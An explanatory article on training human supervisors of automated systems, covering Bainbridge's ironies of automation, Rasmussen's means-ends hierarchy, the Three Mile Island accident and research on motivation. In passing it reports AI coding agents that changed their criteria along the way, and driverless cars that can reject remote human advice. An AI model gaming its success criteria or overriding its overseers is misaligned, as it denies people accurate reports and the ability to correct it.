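# What to teach the people who supervise autonomous systems: system goals, their value, and conflicts between them

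## What supervising an automated system involves and where its goals conflict

In supervisory control, a machine does the controlling while a person sets its aims, monitors it and steps in when needed. In a modern power station, for example, a computer adjusts the fuel and water valves many times a minute. The operator tells the computer what output to hold, checks that it does so, and can take over. The name comes from a comparison with managing staff. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, likened the operator to a manager who gives subordinates general instructions, leaves them to fill in the detail and gets a summary back. Like the manager, the operator cannot see everything and has to make decisions from the summary.

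Control rooms still employ many of the people who do this work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* reports about 43,700 in electricity alone in 2025, including 5,200 who run nuclear reactors and 8,600 who route power across the grid. Pilots do much the same job on a long flight. Newer kinds of operator work further from the machine or oversee more machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, roughly one for every 43. These assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. Software developers now supervise AI coding agents, which plan and carry out multi-step programming tasks and ask permission for some actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey in which 59% of developers used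 such agents. Some people run several at once. In the *ParallelPilot* (2026) experiment, participants with a purpose-built tool kept an average of 3.25 agents going in parallel.

### One shift

Sheridan and Hennessy described the work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene, and learn from what happened. In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan counts diagnosing as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. An imaginary night shift at a gas-fired power station illustrates each step.

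The grid dispatcher wants 300 megawatts until midnight, 180 through the small hours and 350 by six. One of the pumps that feed water to the boiler is out for repair. The operator works out how quickly the unit can reduce its output and when it must start increasing it again with one pump fewer, then enters the targets. The operator spends most of the night monitoring the unit. Roth's *'Finishing the Interface Design'* reports a field study in two Canadian nuclear plants, where operators removed signals that changed without meaning anything, made the important ones harder to miss, and produced information that the designers had not supplied. Roth concluded that monitoring during normal operation is closer to problem-solving than to passively keeping watch.

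The water level in a boiler starts to swing but stays within its alarm limits. The cause could be a failing sensor, a sticking valve or a leaking tube, and each needs a different response. The operator compares the water going in with the steam coming out and finds that they match, so a leak is unlikely. A second level gauge shows the same swing, which rules out the sensor. The valve is the remaining possibility, so the operator switches only that valve to manual, moves it in small steps until the level settles, and calls a technician.

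Handing control back also takes some care, because if the controller's target differs from the actual level when automatic control resumes, the controller will drive the valve hard to close the gap. The operator therefore matches the two before switching over, then watches for several minutes. In the learning step, the operator logs a note about the valve, which is used in planning the next night.

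People who supervise coding agents follow a similar cycle. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers at work and revised the cycle to fit them. Planning and instructing merged into one step because the developers' written plan also served as the instruction. Waiting became a separate stage, during which some developers started other agents and one watched YouTube. The developers did much of their checking in a review after the agent had finished, when they could see the gap between what they had meant and what it had built.

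### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of what goes wrong in this arrangement is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, which comes down to checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not.

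Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge pointed to studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process changed smoothly, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Operators also tend to be needed when something has already broken, so the task is harder than the one they used to do every day.

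Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often and retain little classroom theory they never apply. An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has not had that time to prepare.

Laboratory studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. An operator who has seen the automation work for a long time will not check it well, a habit later researchers called complacency. And if the computer was given the task because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the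 operator cannot verify those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person. The early systems relied on operators who had learned to do the job by hand, experience that their successors would not have.

The paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and some parts have held up better than others. Roth's field study qualifies the part on vigilance, since real control-room operators found ways to stay engaged, though they drew on considerable knowledge of the plant. The part on fading skill now also applies to AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities required to supervise them, and that a stream of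 permission requests trains people to stop reading them. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from people who used AI for other tasks, such as writing essays. The decline is likely among people who oversee agents, but it has so far been less well measured in that group.

Bainbridge wrote mostly about skill and little about what an operator should be trying to achieve, but one observation bears on operators' goals. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connected this with the importance of skill to the people who have it: operators who stay in practice know they can take over, and skill is a large part of their standing at work. Management's goal of keeping the plant on automatic conflicted with the operators' wish to protect their skill, which was arguably good for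 safety.

### Three meanings of "the goal"

In a case like that, people can argue past each other because the word "goal" covers at least three things.

A system goal is a result that the whole system, including its people, exists to achieve. A power station's goals are to supply electricity and to avoid injuring anyone, poisoning the river or wrecking its own machinery.

Another goal is the target that the automation works towards, such as a water level, a temperature or an output of 180 megawatts. Engineers choose targets because reaching them usually serves the system's purpose, but a system can stay on target while something is going wrong. Bainbridge described how automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it. If a boiler tube leaks slowly, the controller opens the feed valve a little more and the water level stays on target until the leak is too large for the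 valve to offset. People can also fixate on a target, as the crew of the Three Mile Island reactor did in 1979 when they cut back emergency cooling water because a level reading was high. For coding agents, the target is usually to pass a set of automatic tests. Developers in the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed complained of agents that met the request with sloppy, repetitive code, or that changed the criteria along the way.

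The remaining meaning is what the organisation rewards. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that whether operators favour speed or accuracy depends partly on the payoffs they perceive, which peer pressure, training and management policy can change. They added that operators may ultimately be working for earnings, their colleagues' approval or job satisfaction. These motives can determine what an operator does, even though no control panel displays them.

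### Three kinds of conflict

A goal conflict occurs when acting for one goal sets back another. In the simplest kind, both are system goals. A pilot who is not happy with an approach can climb away and try again, which is safer but uses more fuel and takes another twenty minutes. Punctuality and safety are both proper goals for an airline, and restating them would not remove the conflict. Sheridan and Hennessy traced such conflicts to the fact that one piece of equipment or one action in a complex system usually serves several goals, so changing it for one goal affects the others.

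A conflict between stated and rewarded goals looks similar to the operator but has a different cause. Suppose the rule in a station's manual is to shut down when in doubt, but the operators' annual bonus depends on how many hours the station runs. The rule already establishes which goal comes first, but the bonus gives operators a financial reason to keep the station running when they are in doubt.

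The operator and the automation can also disagree. Waymo's driverless taxis can reject suggestions from remote staff, as Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported. This protects passengers when the person is wrong but endangers them when the car is wrong. The companies may also overrate the protection. After a 2026 inquiry into driverless-vehicle operators, the Office of Senator Markey reported that every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car cast doubt on that claim.

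### Normal and abnormal conditions

The difficulty of handling these conflicts depends a good deal on the state of the plant. In normal conditions, the plant operates within planned limits. This includes rare tasks, such as starting up after a long outage, if they were planned. In abnormal conditions, the plant has departed from those limits and needs a special response. An emergency is a severe abnormal condition.

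Under normal conditions, operators have time to think, and the conflicts between goals are small and repetitive. For example, an operator puts off a pump test until after the morning peak. Nothing goes wrong, so putting it off is easier the next time. That day's figures include the output saved by the delay, but the lost margin of safety is not recorded anywhere.

In abnormal conditions the danger is clear, but time is short and the operator may not know what has failed. Bainbridge sorted failures by speed. If a failure develops within seconds, only automatic equipment can respond. Operators can handle somewhat slower failures with responses they have practised until they are second nature, and if the process can wait several minutes, they can work out what is happening. Several minutes may still be too few. Johnsen and Park (2025) say in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI,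 and remote oversight* that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. A display that suits normal running may also hide the start of something abnormal. Written procedures cannot cover every fault, so operators have to fill the gaps, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train them to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

### Knowing the goals and acting on them

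Training for this work usually covers what the system is for and which procedures to follow. The same imaginary night shift is a test of whether that is enough. At half past four a turbine bearing is running hot, though not hot enough to trip the turbine automatically. The operator could cut the load and send someone to look, but lets it run and brings the unit up for the morning as planned. If an instructor asked the next day, the operator could still name every goal of the station.

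Perhaps the operator does not much care about protecting the turbine. It belongs to the company, another crew will do the repair, and cutting load means a form and two awkward phone calls. Another lecture on protecting turbines would tell this operator nothing new, because the operator already knows the goal but does not value it enough to accept personal inconvenience for it. Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers suggests how wide the gap between knowing and doing can be. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not random, and people who use agents heavily may simply hear of more incidents, so the result does little to show that knowledge makes people careless,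 but it does count against the idea that telling people about a danger is enough to make them guard against it.

An operator may also care a great deal but not know which goal comes first, for example when the grid is short of power on a cold morning and hospitals depend on it. Urging this operator to care more won't help, because they are already trying to do right by everyone. Teaching how the goals depend on one another might help. Protecting a turbine also protects the power supply, for instance, since a wrecked turbine will supply nobody for months. Practice at making the choice under time pressure might help too.

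An operator may also know that the load should come down but fail to act because they believe the decision belongs to someone else, or because they remember what happened to a colleague who cut load over a false alarm. Sheridan and Hennessy described a similar problem with computer advice, where operators stop overriding it under any circumstances if the consequences to them of a mistaken override are too serious. Training can correct a false belief about who may decide, but if the belief is true, the rules need to change. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the knowledge, skills and motivation that the overseer must bring from the clear responsibilities and sufficient time that the organisation must provide. They also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power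 to prevent it.

All three operators let the bearing run hot until morning, and an instructor can't tell which kind of operator they are teaching by asking only for a list of goals. Asking the operator to choose between two goals and explain why will reveal trouble with priorities. Asking what happened to the last person who cut load on a suspicion will reveal doubts about permission. Not caring is the hardest problem to detect by asking, because it shows mainly in what operators do when acting for the goal requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching.

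## Teaching how a system's goals depend on one another

To decide which goal comes first, an operator who cares about all of them has to know which goal serves which. A list can include "supply the town", "protect the turbine" and "hold the water level" without showing that the water level matters only because running dry wrecks a boiler. The operator also has to know how each action affects goals other than the one it is aimed at. It also helps to know why the designers ranked the goals as they did, because any ranking rests on assumptions about the plant, and an operator who knows those assumptions has a chance of noticing when they no longer hold.

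### Rasmussen's hierarchy at a small waterworks

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised a standard way to show how a system's goals depend on one another, called the means-ends hierarchy or abstraction hierarchy. It describes a plant at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts, such as pipes. Each level is the means of achieving the level above. The table applies the hierarchy to an imaginary waterworks that filters river water, adds chlorine and stores the water in a tank on a hill above a small town.

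| Level | What it describes | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for and the limits it must respect | Safe water at the taps, water for fire hydrants, an affordable electricity bill |
| Abstract function | The balances that show whether the plant is meeting its purpose | Water entering the tank against water leaving it; chlorine added against chlorine used up |
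| Generalised function | The jobs to be done, whatever equipment does them | Filtering, disinfecting, storing, pumping |
| Physical function | What each piece of equipment does, and its limits | The pump fills the tank but overheats if it runs dry; the doser adds chlorine in proportion to the flow |
| Physical form | What the equipment looks like and where it is | The doser's shut-off valve is behind the filter and has a stiff handle |

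For any item in the table, the items above it show why it is there, and the items below it show how the plant does it. For example, the pump runs to fill the tank, and the tank is kept full so that the town has water.

Most items serve more than one purpose, and a list of goals doesn't show operators this. Suppose the tank holds 100 cubic metres, the town uses 60 an hour, and the standing instruction is to keep the tank at least 60% full. The operator thinks of the tank as a reserve for fires. The fire brigade needs only 20 cubic metres, so on an afternoon when electricity is expensive the operator lets the level fall to 25% and plans to refill the tank overnight. But the tank also holds the water while chlorine kills germs, which takes about half an hour. Water spends an hour in the tank when it is 60% full, but only 25 minutes when it is 25% full. The operator has saved money by making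 the water less safe, without knowing that the tank's level affected safety.

The reasons behind a ranking matter too. The designers of this waterworks made the pump stop if the chlorine doser fails, which puts safe water ahead of plentiful water. This is sensible because untreated water could make thousands of people ill, and the tank can supply the town for an hour while someone repairs the doser. But if a warehouse catches fire while the doser is broken, the hydrants will soon empty the tank, and firefighters can use untreated water. An operator who knows only the ranking would have to choose between breaking a rule and letting the hydrants run dry, while one who knows the reason for it can ask for permission to restart the pump and have the town warned to boil tap water.

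The hierarchy can include people as well as equipment. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) applied a four-level version to a bicycle and its rider. The top level was the purpose, a safe and effective ride to a destination. The functions below it included propulsion, route planning and tracking the energy left in both rider and machine. The bottom level included the rider's muscles and nervous system alongside the mechanical parts. A power station's hierarchy could include an operator's alertness in the same way, since several of the station's goals depend on it. However, the bicycle analysis was meant to help divide work between people and machines, and the hierarchy's main users have been analysts and display designers. The hierarchy is a good guide to what to teach, but it is not yet a proven teaching method.

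### How a lower goal displaced a higher one at Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, is the best-known case of operators protecting a lower goal at the expense of the higher one it served. The reactor heats water under high pressure, which keeps the water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to this cooling system, holds water at the bottom and steam at the top. The steam acts as a cushion. If water fills the tank, which operators call "going solid", the cushion is gone and a small change in temperature can raise the pressure sharply, which may damage the pipes.

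Keeping the pressurizer from filling was therefore a reasonable goal. It helped keep the pipes intact, intact pipes kept water over the reactor core, and the water kept the fuel from overheating and releasing radioactive material. Operators also used the pressurizer level to judge how much water was in the whole system, because the plant had no gauge for the water over the core. This works as long as the pressurizer is the only place that contains steam.

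At four in the morning a malfunction made the pressure rise. A relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened, as it should, but did not close again when the pressure dropped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and the reactor kept losing coolant through it for over two hours.

The emergency pumps started automatically and sent in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The falling pressure let water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, towards the open valve. The level there rose even though the system as a whole was losing water. The operators saw the level rising, feared that the plant was going solid, and cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the metal casing failed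 on around 90% of the fuel rods.

The operators had given up cooling water to save the steam cushion, which was there to protect that water. A full pressurizer might have damaged some pipes, but an uncovered core was bound to overheat. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, even with the valve stuck open.

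The operators were doing what they had learned to do. The President's Commission wrote that they were "conditioned to maintain the specified water level in the pressurizer". The commissioners thought the training might have been adequate for normal running, but found that it covered serious accidents too little and left even senior operators without the depth of understanding they needed. The written procedure for a stuck relief valve did not mention that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed a second valve, the block valve. Safety planning had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which automatic equipment has to handle, and had paid too little attention to small leaks, where much more depends on what the operators understand.

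Another crew had already made the same mistake at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency flow. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another utility also spotted the problem, but the operators received no new instructions. The crews at the two plants misread the same gauge in the same way, most likely because of something they were both taught.

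The design of the control room contributed to the accident along with the operators' training. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind, so even operators who understood the plant better might have struggled. Still, the operators could see the pressure falling while the level rose, and anyone who knew why the level normally tracks the amount of water would have had a reason to distrust the level reading.

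### What an operator has to work out

After the accident, American plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that a crew could protect a few critical safety functions, such as core cooling, without first having to identify the fault. The regulator then commissioned a study of the thinking required in rarer accidents, in which the core overheats beyond what the plant was designed for and there may be no detailed procedures left to follow. *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994) divided that thinking into six processes, adapted from a model of decision-making also by Rasmussen.

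At Three Mile Island, the six processes would have gone roughly as follows. The crew would have monitored the pressurizer level and the pressure, and interpreted the current state as a leak. They would have determined the implications, which were that the core would soon be uncovered and that cooling it should take priority over pressurizer level. They would have planned to close the block valve and leave the pumps running, carried out that plan (control), and checked whether the pressure recovered (feedback). The actual crew misinterpreted the current state and therefore pursued the wrong goal.

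The operator works out goals in the third process, determining implications. The operator predicts how the situation will develop and uses the prediction to decide what most needs protecting, weighing how soon each threat will arrive, how bad it would be and how much is known about the risk. The operator also has to judge whether a suggested goal is valid, then break the chosen goal into subgoals, such as getting a particular pump working again. One action can sometimes serve two goals, but pursuing one goal can also delay the other or make it harder to reach.

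Mumaw and colleagues noticed that emergency procedures give operators little practice at any of this. The goals are often implicit, because the people who wrote the procedures had already ranked them and turned the ranking into a sequence of steps. Operators can follow the steps correctly for years without thinking about the ranking, and may come to regard it as fixed.

Subgoals can also look like mistakes. In a study of Rubik's Cube that Mumaw and colleagues cite, skilled solvers chose positions that seemed further from the solution because they knew how to finish from there. Reactor operators may similarly have to let water out of a reactor to lower its pressure. Someone who judges each step by whether it immediately improves a reading will reject moves like these.

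Operators need this kind of reasoning even when they have good procedures. The report describes crews in a training simulator dealing with a leak from the high-pressure cooling system, inside the reactor's containment building, into a low-pressure system outside it. Symptoms appeared in parts of the plant that operators do not usually connect. Several crews suspected the leak and phoned the auxiliary building to ask for a search well before they reached that step in the procedure. While one crew had to wait at a step in its procedure, it worked through a more suitable one. In one case, crews followed the instructions for a stable steam pressure reading even though the reading was falling, because they understood what that part of the procedure was for.

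Mumaw and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding makes crews more efficient, and it probably did here. But the study did not compare these crews with others who understood less, so we can't tell from it how large the benefit was. The safety of departing from a procedure's exact steps also depends on how well the crew understands the situation. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, had a wrong explanation for what they were seeing.

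### Twelve accidents with no right answer

The research team wrote 12 accident scenarios, six for each of the two main types of American reactor, to see how people would cope when goals conflict. Each scenario ended with a suggestion from a fictitious colleague. A panel of four to six power company staff was to discuss the suggestion around a table while the researchers watched how they reached a decision. There was no correct answer. Four of the scenarios show particularly well how goals depend on one another.

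In one, an earthquake drains the tanks that hold water mixed with boron. Boron absorbs neutrons, which helps keep the nuclear chain reaction stopped. The colleague suggests pumping in plain water. Many operators would refuse, because their procedures rank stopping the chain reaction above cooling the core. But without water the core will melt, and a restarted reaction is acceptable here if the water can carry away all the heat. As with the broken doser at the waterworks, the usual ranking no longer applies because the circumstances behind it have changed.

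In another, the containment building has filled with steam from a leak and hydrogen from the overheated fuel. The hydrogen cannot burn while there is so much steam. When the power comes back, the procedure is to turn on the cooling fans. This normally protects the building by lowering the pressure, but here it would also condense the steam, and the hydrogen might then explode.

In a third scenario, one tank feeds both the sprays that cool the containment building and the pumps that cool the core, and a fault prevents the water from being collected and reused. The procedure requires one spray pump to keep running, but the colleague wants to turn it off to save water for the core. In the fourth, the question is whether to release the reactor's pressure early. That would use up cooling water and make the core overheat sooner. But if molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, having released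 the pressure would keep the fuel from spraying into the containment building under high pressure and threatening the last barrier between the fuel and the public.

The panels never met because the research programme changed. Instead, the team checked whether its six-process model covered everything people would have to do in the scenarios, and found no significant gaps. This was not a demanding test, because the same team had written the scenarios and adapted the model. The scenarios are good material for a classroom discussion, but nobody learned from them how operators actually choose.

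### Techniques for teaching goals and subgoals

The report reviews 19 training techniques. Three of them teach goals and subgoals directly, and Mumaw and colleagues assigned the skill of ranking goals to those three.

Cognitive apprenticeship starts with an expert doing the whole task while thinking aloud, so learners hear the goals as well as see the actions. Learners then do the task themselves. The teacher helps with whatever they can't yet manage, often just by reminding them of the next subgoal, and gradually withdraws that help. Learners also explain their reasoning, criticise one another's attempts and compare their own with the expert's. The strongest results came from teaching children to read. Pupils and teachers worked through a text together, summarising it, asking questions, clearing up difficulties and predicting what came next. Comprehension scores rose from 15% to 85% after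 about 20 sessions, and most of the improvement remained several months later.

In a control room, an instructor could replay the Three Mile Island leak on a simulator and explain each decision. The instructor would point out that the water level in the pressurizer is rising while the pressure is falling, and that the level is useful only as a guide to how much water is in the cooling system, which it isn't showing reliably during this leak. The trainee would then handle a similar leak, and the instructor would step in only to ask what the level is for.

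In coached practice, learners work through complete problems on a computer that compares their moves with an expert's. One early program, WEST, used a board game in which children combined three numbers to decide how far to move. A smaller total was sometimes better than the largest one, because it could land the child on a shortcut or knock an opponent back. The program offered advice when a child missed such a chance. A later program, SHERLOCK, taught US Air Force technicians to find faults in complex electronics and gave hints when they asked. In early evaluations, about 25 hours with it gave technicians the equivalent of about four years' experience on the job. But the technicians had only one goal, finding the fault, so this result provides little evidence about whether coaching would help people choose between goals.

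The last of the three techniques makes learners plan before they act. It grew out of a problem with an earlier computer tutor for the programming language LISP, which concentrated on the command needed at each point and corrected mistakes immediately. Some learners never grasped the overall structure of what they were writing. A replacement called GIL had learners first build a diagram of the program, showing what went into each step and what came out. When they got stuck, GIL first gave a hint about the subgoal, and gave details only if they asked again. An operator could do the same exercise by drawing on paper the chain from a valve up to the goal it serves before touching the controls.

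Another of the 19 techniques deals with wrong rules that happen to work during training. Researchers who studied children's subtraction found about 100 such rules. For example, a child doing problems like 65 minus 19 may learn to borrow from the leftmost column, which works when there are only two digits. Given 365 minus 109, the child borrows from the 3 instead of the 6 and gets 166 instead of 256. Teachers tended to dismiss such answers as random slips, but the children were applying a rule consistently. "If the pressurizer is filling, cut the flow" is a rule of this kind. It works in every exercise where the level rises because of extra water, so an instructor will discover that a trainee believes it only by setting an exercise where it fails.

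A related technique does this on purpose. Learners start with a simple picture of how a system works and use it to solve problems until they meet one they can't solve with it. Then they learn a fuller picture. In an early trial, trainees' problem-solving improved significantly, but there were only seven of them.

Mumaw and colleagues acknowledged that most of the 19 techniques had not been extensively developed or evaluated, and that nobody had yet combined them into a full course. The evidence for teaching goals came mainly from schoolchildren, programmers and technicians. The methods look promising for operators, but readers should not expect the figures from reading lessons and electronics workshops to carry over to a control room.

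### When explaining the system helps

Two laboratory experiments compared explanation with instruction more directly. Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught people to use the control panel of a fictional starship's weapon. One group learned the procedures by rote. The other group first learned how the device worked inside and then received the same procedure training. The second group learned the procedures faster, remembered them more accurately and carried them out more quickly. They were also far more likely to find a shortcut when a procedure was needlessly long.

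A follow-up experiment found that the helpful part of the explanation was the specific information about how the components and controls were connected, because people could use it to work out what to do next. General principles and background about the device did not help.

The other experiment was less encouraging. In *The Effects of Type of Knowledge upon Human Problem Solving in a Process Control Task* (1985), Morris and Rouse had people keep up production in a simulated process plant while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar faults. Some received guidelines for operating the plant, some learned the principles by which its parts affected one another, some received both, and some had only minimal instructions. A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things. But the teaching made no difference to how much they produced, or to how well they diagnosed unfamiliar faults,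 where one would most expect principles to help. The people with guidelines did run the plant more steadily.

The two results are compatible. The starship panel was simple enough that people could get from the explanation to the right switch in a step or two. In a plant whose parts all affect one another, a person can know the principles and still not see what they imply for the fault at hand. Mumaw and colleagues use the term "inert knowledge" for facts that people can repeat in a classroom but do not use at work. They recommend teaching each fact during a realistic task that requires it.

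Explaining the system is worth the time when an operator can use the explanation to decide what to do next, or to recognise when a familiar reading or rule has stopped being reliable. It probably adds little when a procedure already gives the right action and its assumptions hold, or when the explanation is too general to point to any action. It might have helped the crew at Three Mile Island to be told that the pressurizer level shows how much water there is only while the pressure is high enough to stop the rest of the system from boiling. Another lecture on thermodynamics probably would not have helped. Trainees could practise using this fact in two simulator exercises that start with the same rising level. In one the pressure is also rising and reducing the flow is correct, and in the other the pressure is falling and the pumps must stay on.

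## Getting operators to value the goals they are taught

The two pressurizer exercises teach operators when the cooling pumps have to stay on. But an operator can know a goal without valuing it, like the one on the imaginary night shift who did not care about the turbine. Valuing a goal means being willing to make personal sacrifices for it. Teaching that takes different methods from teaching facts and skills, and instructors need a different way to check whether those methods worked.

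### Valuing as a result of training

The second volume of the *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (David Krathwohl, Benjamin Bloom and Bertram Masia, 1964) describes five stages of learning an attitude. For example, a trainee might learn the rule that output must be reduced when a turbine bearing runs hot. At the receiving stage, the trainee is willing to hear why the rule exists. At the responding stage, they follow it when the instructor asks. At the valuing stage, they follow it unprompted and will defend it to a colleague who finds it fussy. At the organising stage, they work out where the turbine ranks among other things they value, such as a steady power supply and getting along with the crew. At the last stage, they act on the value so consistently that their colleagues could predict what they will do.

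An attendance sheet is evidence that trainees received a message, and a supervised exercise is evidence that they can respond to it, but neither is evidence that they value the goals they were taught. The stages are a way of sorting course objectives, so they help an instructor decide what to look for more than how to bring it about.

Kraiger, Ford and Salas brought attitudes into the evaluation of workplace training in 1993, in *Application of Cognitive, Skill-Based, and Affective Theories of Learning Outcomes to New Methods of Training Evaluation*. They sorted the outcomes of training into knowledge, skill, and a third group that covers attitudes and motivation. Each needs its own measure, because a trainee can do well on one and badly on another. They also wanted evaluators to measure both what a trainee's attitude is and how strongly the trainee holds it. Strength matters a good deal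 for operators, because nearly everyone in a control room is in favour of safety but they differ in how firmly they hold to it when it is inconvenient.

### Fitting intentions

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, include the overseer's intentions in their definition of effective oversight. On their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they can change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), control their own actions and attention (self-control), and have intentions that fit the role "or some other relevant standard". They include intentions because someone unwilling to make the effort to reduce a risk will not reduce it, however much power, knowledge and self-control they have.

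The claim fits the operator who let the bearing run hot despite having the controls, the temperature reading and a clear head. But it is an argument about what "effective" means, and it sets a fairly low bar. An operator who cuts load only to avoid a reprimand also intends the right thing, and will be effective for as long as a reprimand is likely. Valuing the goal matters because it can keep the operator intending the right thing after the threat has gone.

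*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have fitting intentions. The suggestion comes from design workshops and theories of what makes jobs motivating, which leaves open how much a better job would change what an indifferent overseer wants.

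### Complying and agreeing

Internalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold a goal set by others as their own. Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop in the 1970s, grades internalisation by people's reasons for acting. The table applies these grades to operators who all cut load when a bearing is hot, but for different reasons.

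| Type of motivation | The operator's reason | How far the operator has internalised the goal |
|---|---|---|
| External | "I'll be in trouble if I don't" | Not at all |
| Introjected | "I'd feel guilty if I didn't" | Partly |
| Identified | "A wrecked turbine would hurt people I care about" | Fully |
| Integrated | "Looking after the plant is part of who I am and fits the rest of what I believe" | Most fully |

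*Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* (Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues, 2018) reviews the outcomes that tend to accompany each type of motivation, mostly among school and university students. External motivation is associated with the poorest results, and the behaviour tends to stop when the reward or threat does. Guilt gets people to make an effort at first, but it is also associated with anxiety and with dropping out later. People who see the personal point of a task persist longer and perform better. In one set of studies the paper describes, students who enjoyed their work had higher wellbeing, but seeing the point of the work was what predicted performance. This is encouraging because supervising a steady process is often dull, and instructors may not have to make it fun.

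Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who do well at something may come to see the point of it afterwards. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, and found strong support for using the theory as a whole in workplaces, health care and education. But Ryan is one of the theory's founders, and the team did not publish its plan for the review in advance.

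Vansteenkiste and colleagues know of no evidence that strict enforcement by itself leads people to believe in a rule once the pressure stops, and they warn that pressure can provoke defiance. They also reject the idea that people must start at the top of the table and work down, so an instructor can aim for the third row from the first day.

### Giving a reason, admitting the cost and leaving a choice

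Much of the practical advice is based on an experiment that used a task rather like monitoring. In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) had university students watch a screen and press a key whenever a dot of light appeared. They varied how many of three supports each student received: a reason for doing the task, an acknowledgement that it might be boring, and wording that invited rather than ordered the student to do it. The students then had a free period in which they could carry on or stop. Those who had received more supports felt they had more choice, thought the task more worthwhile and were more likely to keep going.

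A minority of the students who had received little support also kept going. Their persistence was unrelated to how they felt about the task or whether they thought it worthwhile, so they had probably introjected the demand. In a control room, they would look like excellent operators, at least for a while.

The students did one harmless task for a short time, with no competing goal, so the result is little evidence of how long the effect lasts or how well it stands up to a bonus. It also doesn't separate the effect of the reason from that of the other supports. Jang (2008) tested a reason alone by giving it to some students before a dull statistics lesson. Observers saw more engagement in that group, and the gap widened during the lesson because the other students' attention declined. The students given a reason also understood the concepts better. In Jang's view, a good reason shows learners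 a value they would otherwise miss and explains why the lesson deserves their effort.

The reason an instructor gives for a goal has to make sense to the learner. Vansteenkiste and colleagues warn teachers against justifying a rule by saying that someone above them imposed it. In a control room, the equivalent is "the regulator makes us do it." An instructor explaining the monthly test of a standby pump would do better to describe a night when the main pump failed and the crew needed the standby. Vansteenkiste and colleagues also describe a study at a Canadian telecommunications company, where employees who felt that managers had explained a reorganisation and considered their point of view accepted it more readily 13 months later. Employees who were already content may have judged their managers more kindly, so the study is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it covers a real workplace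 and a longer time.

Safety training usually presents safety as worthwhile, so it is easy to leave out the drawbacks. An honest instructor would admit that cutting load for the hot bearing means filling in a form and making two awkward phone calls, with a fair chance that the bearing was fine. A trainee who has never heard this may decide during the first call that the instructor did not know the job.

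Choice is harder to offer, since nobody can let operators choose whether to keep a reactor cool. They can still choose when in the shift to test a pump, or help to write the checklist. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that drone overseers with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than those with one. Operators who feel that nothing depends on them have little reason to sacrifice anything for the result. However, the finding concerns how responsible people felt, and may not carry over to what they do next time.

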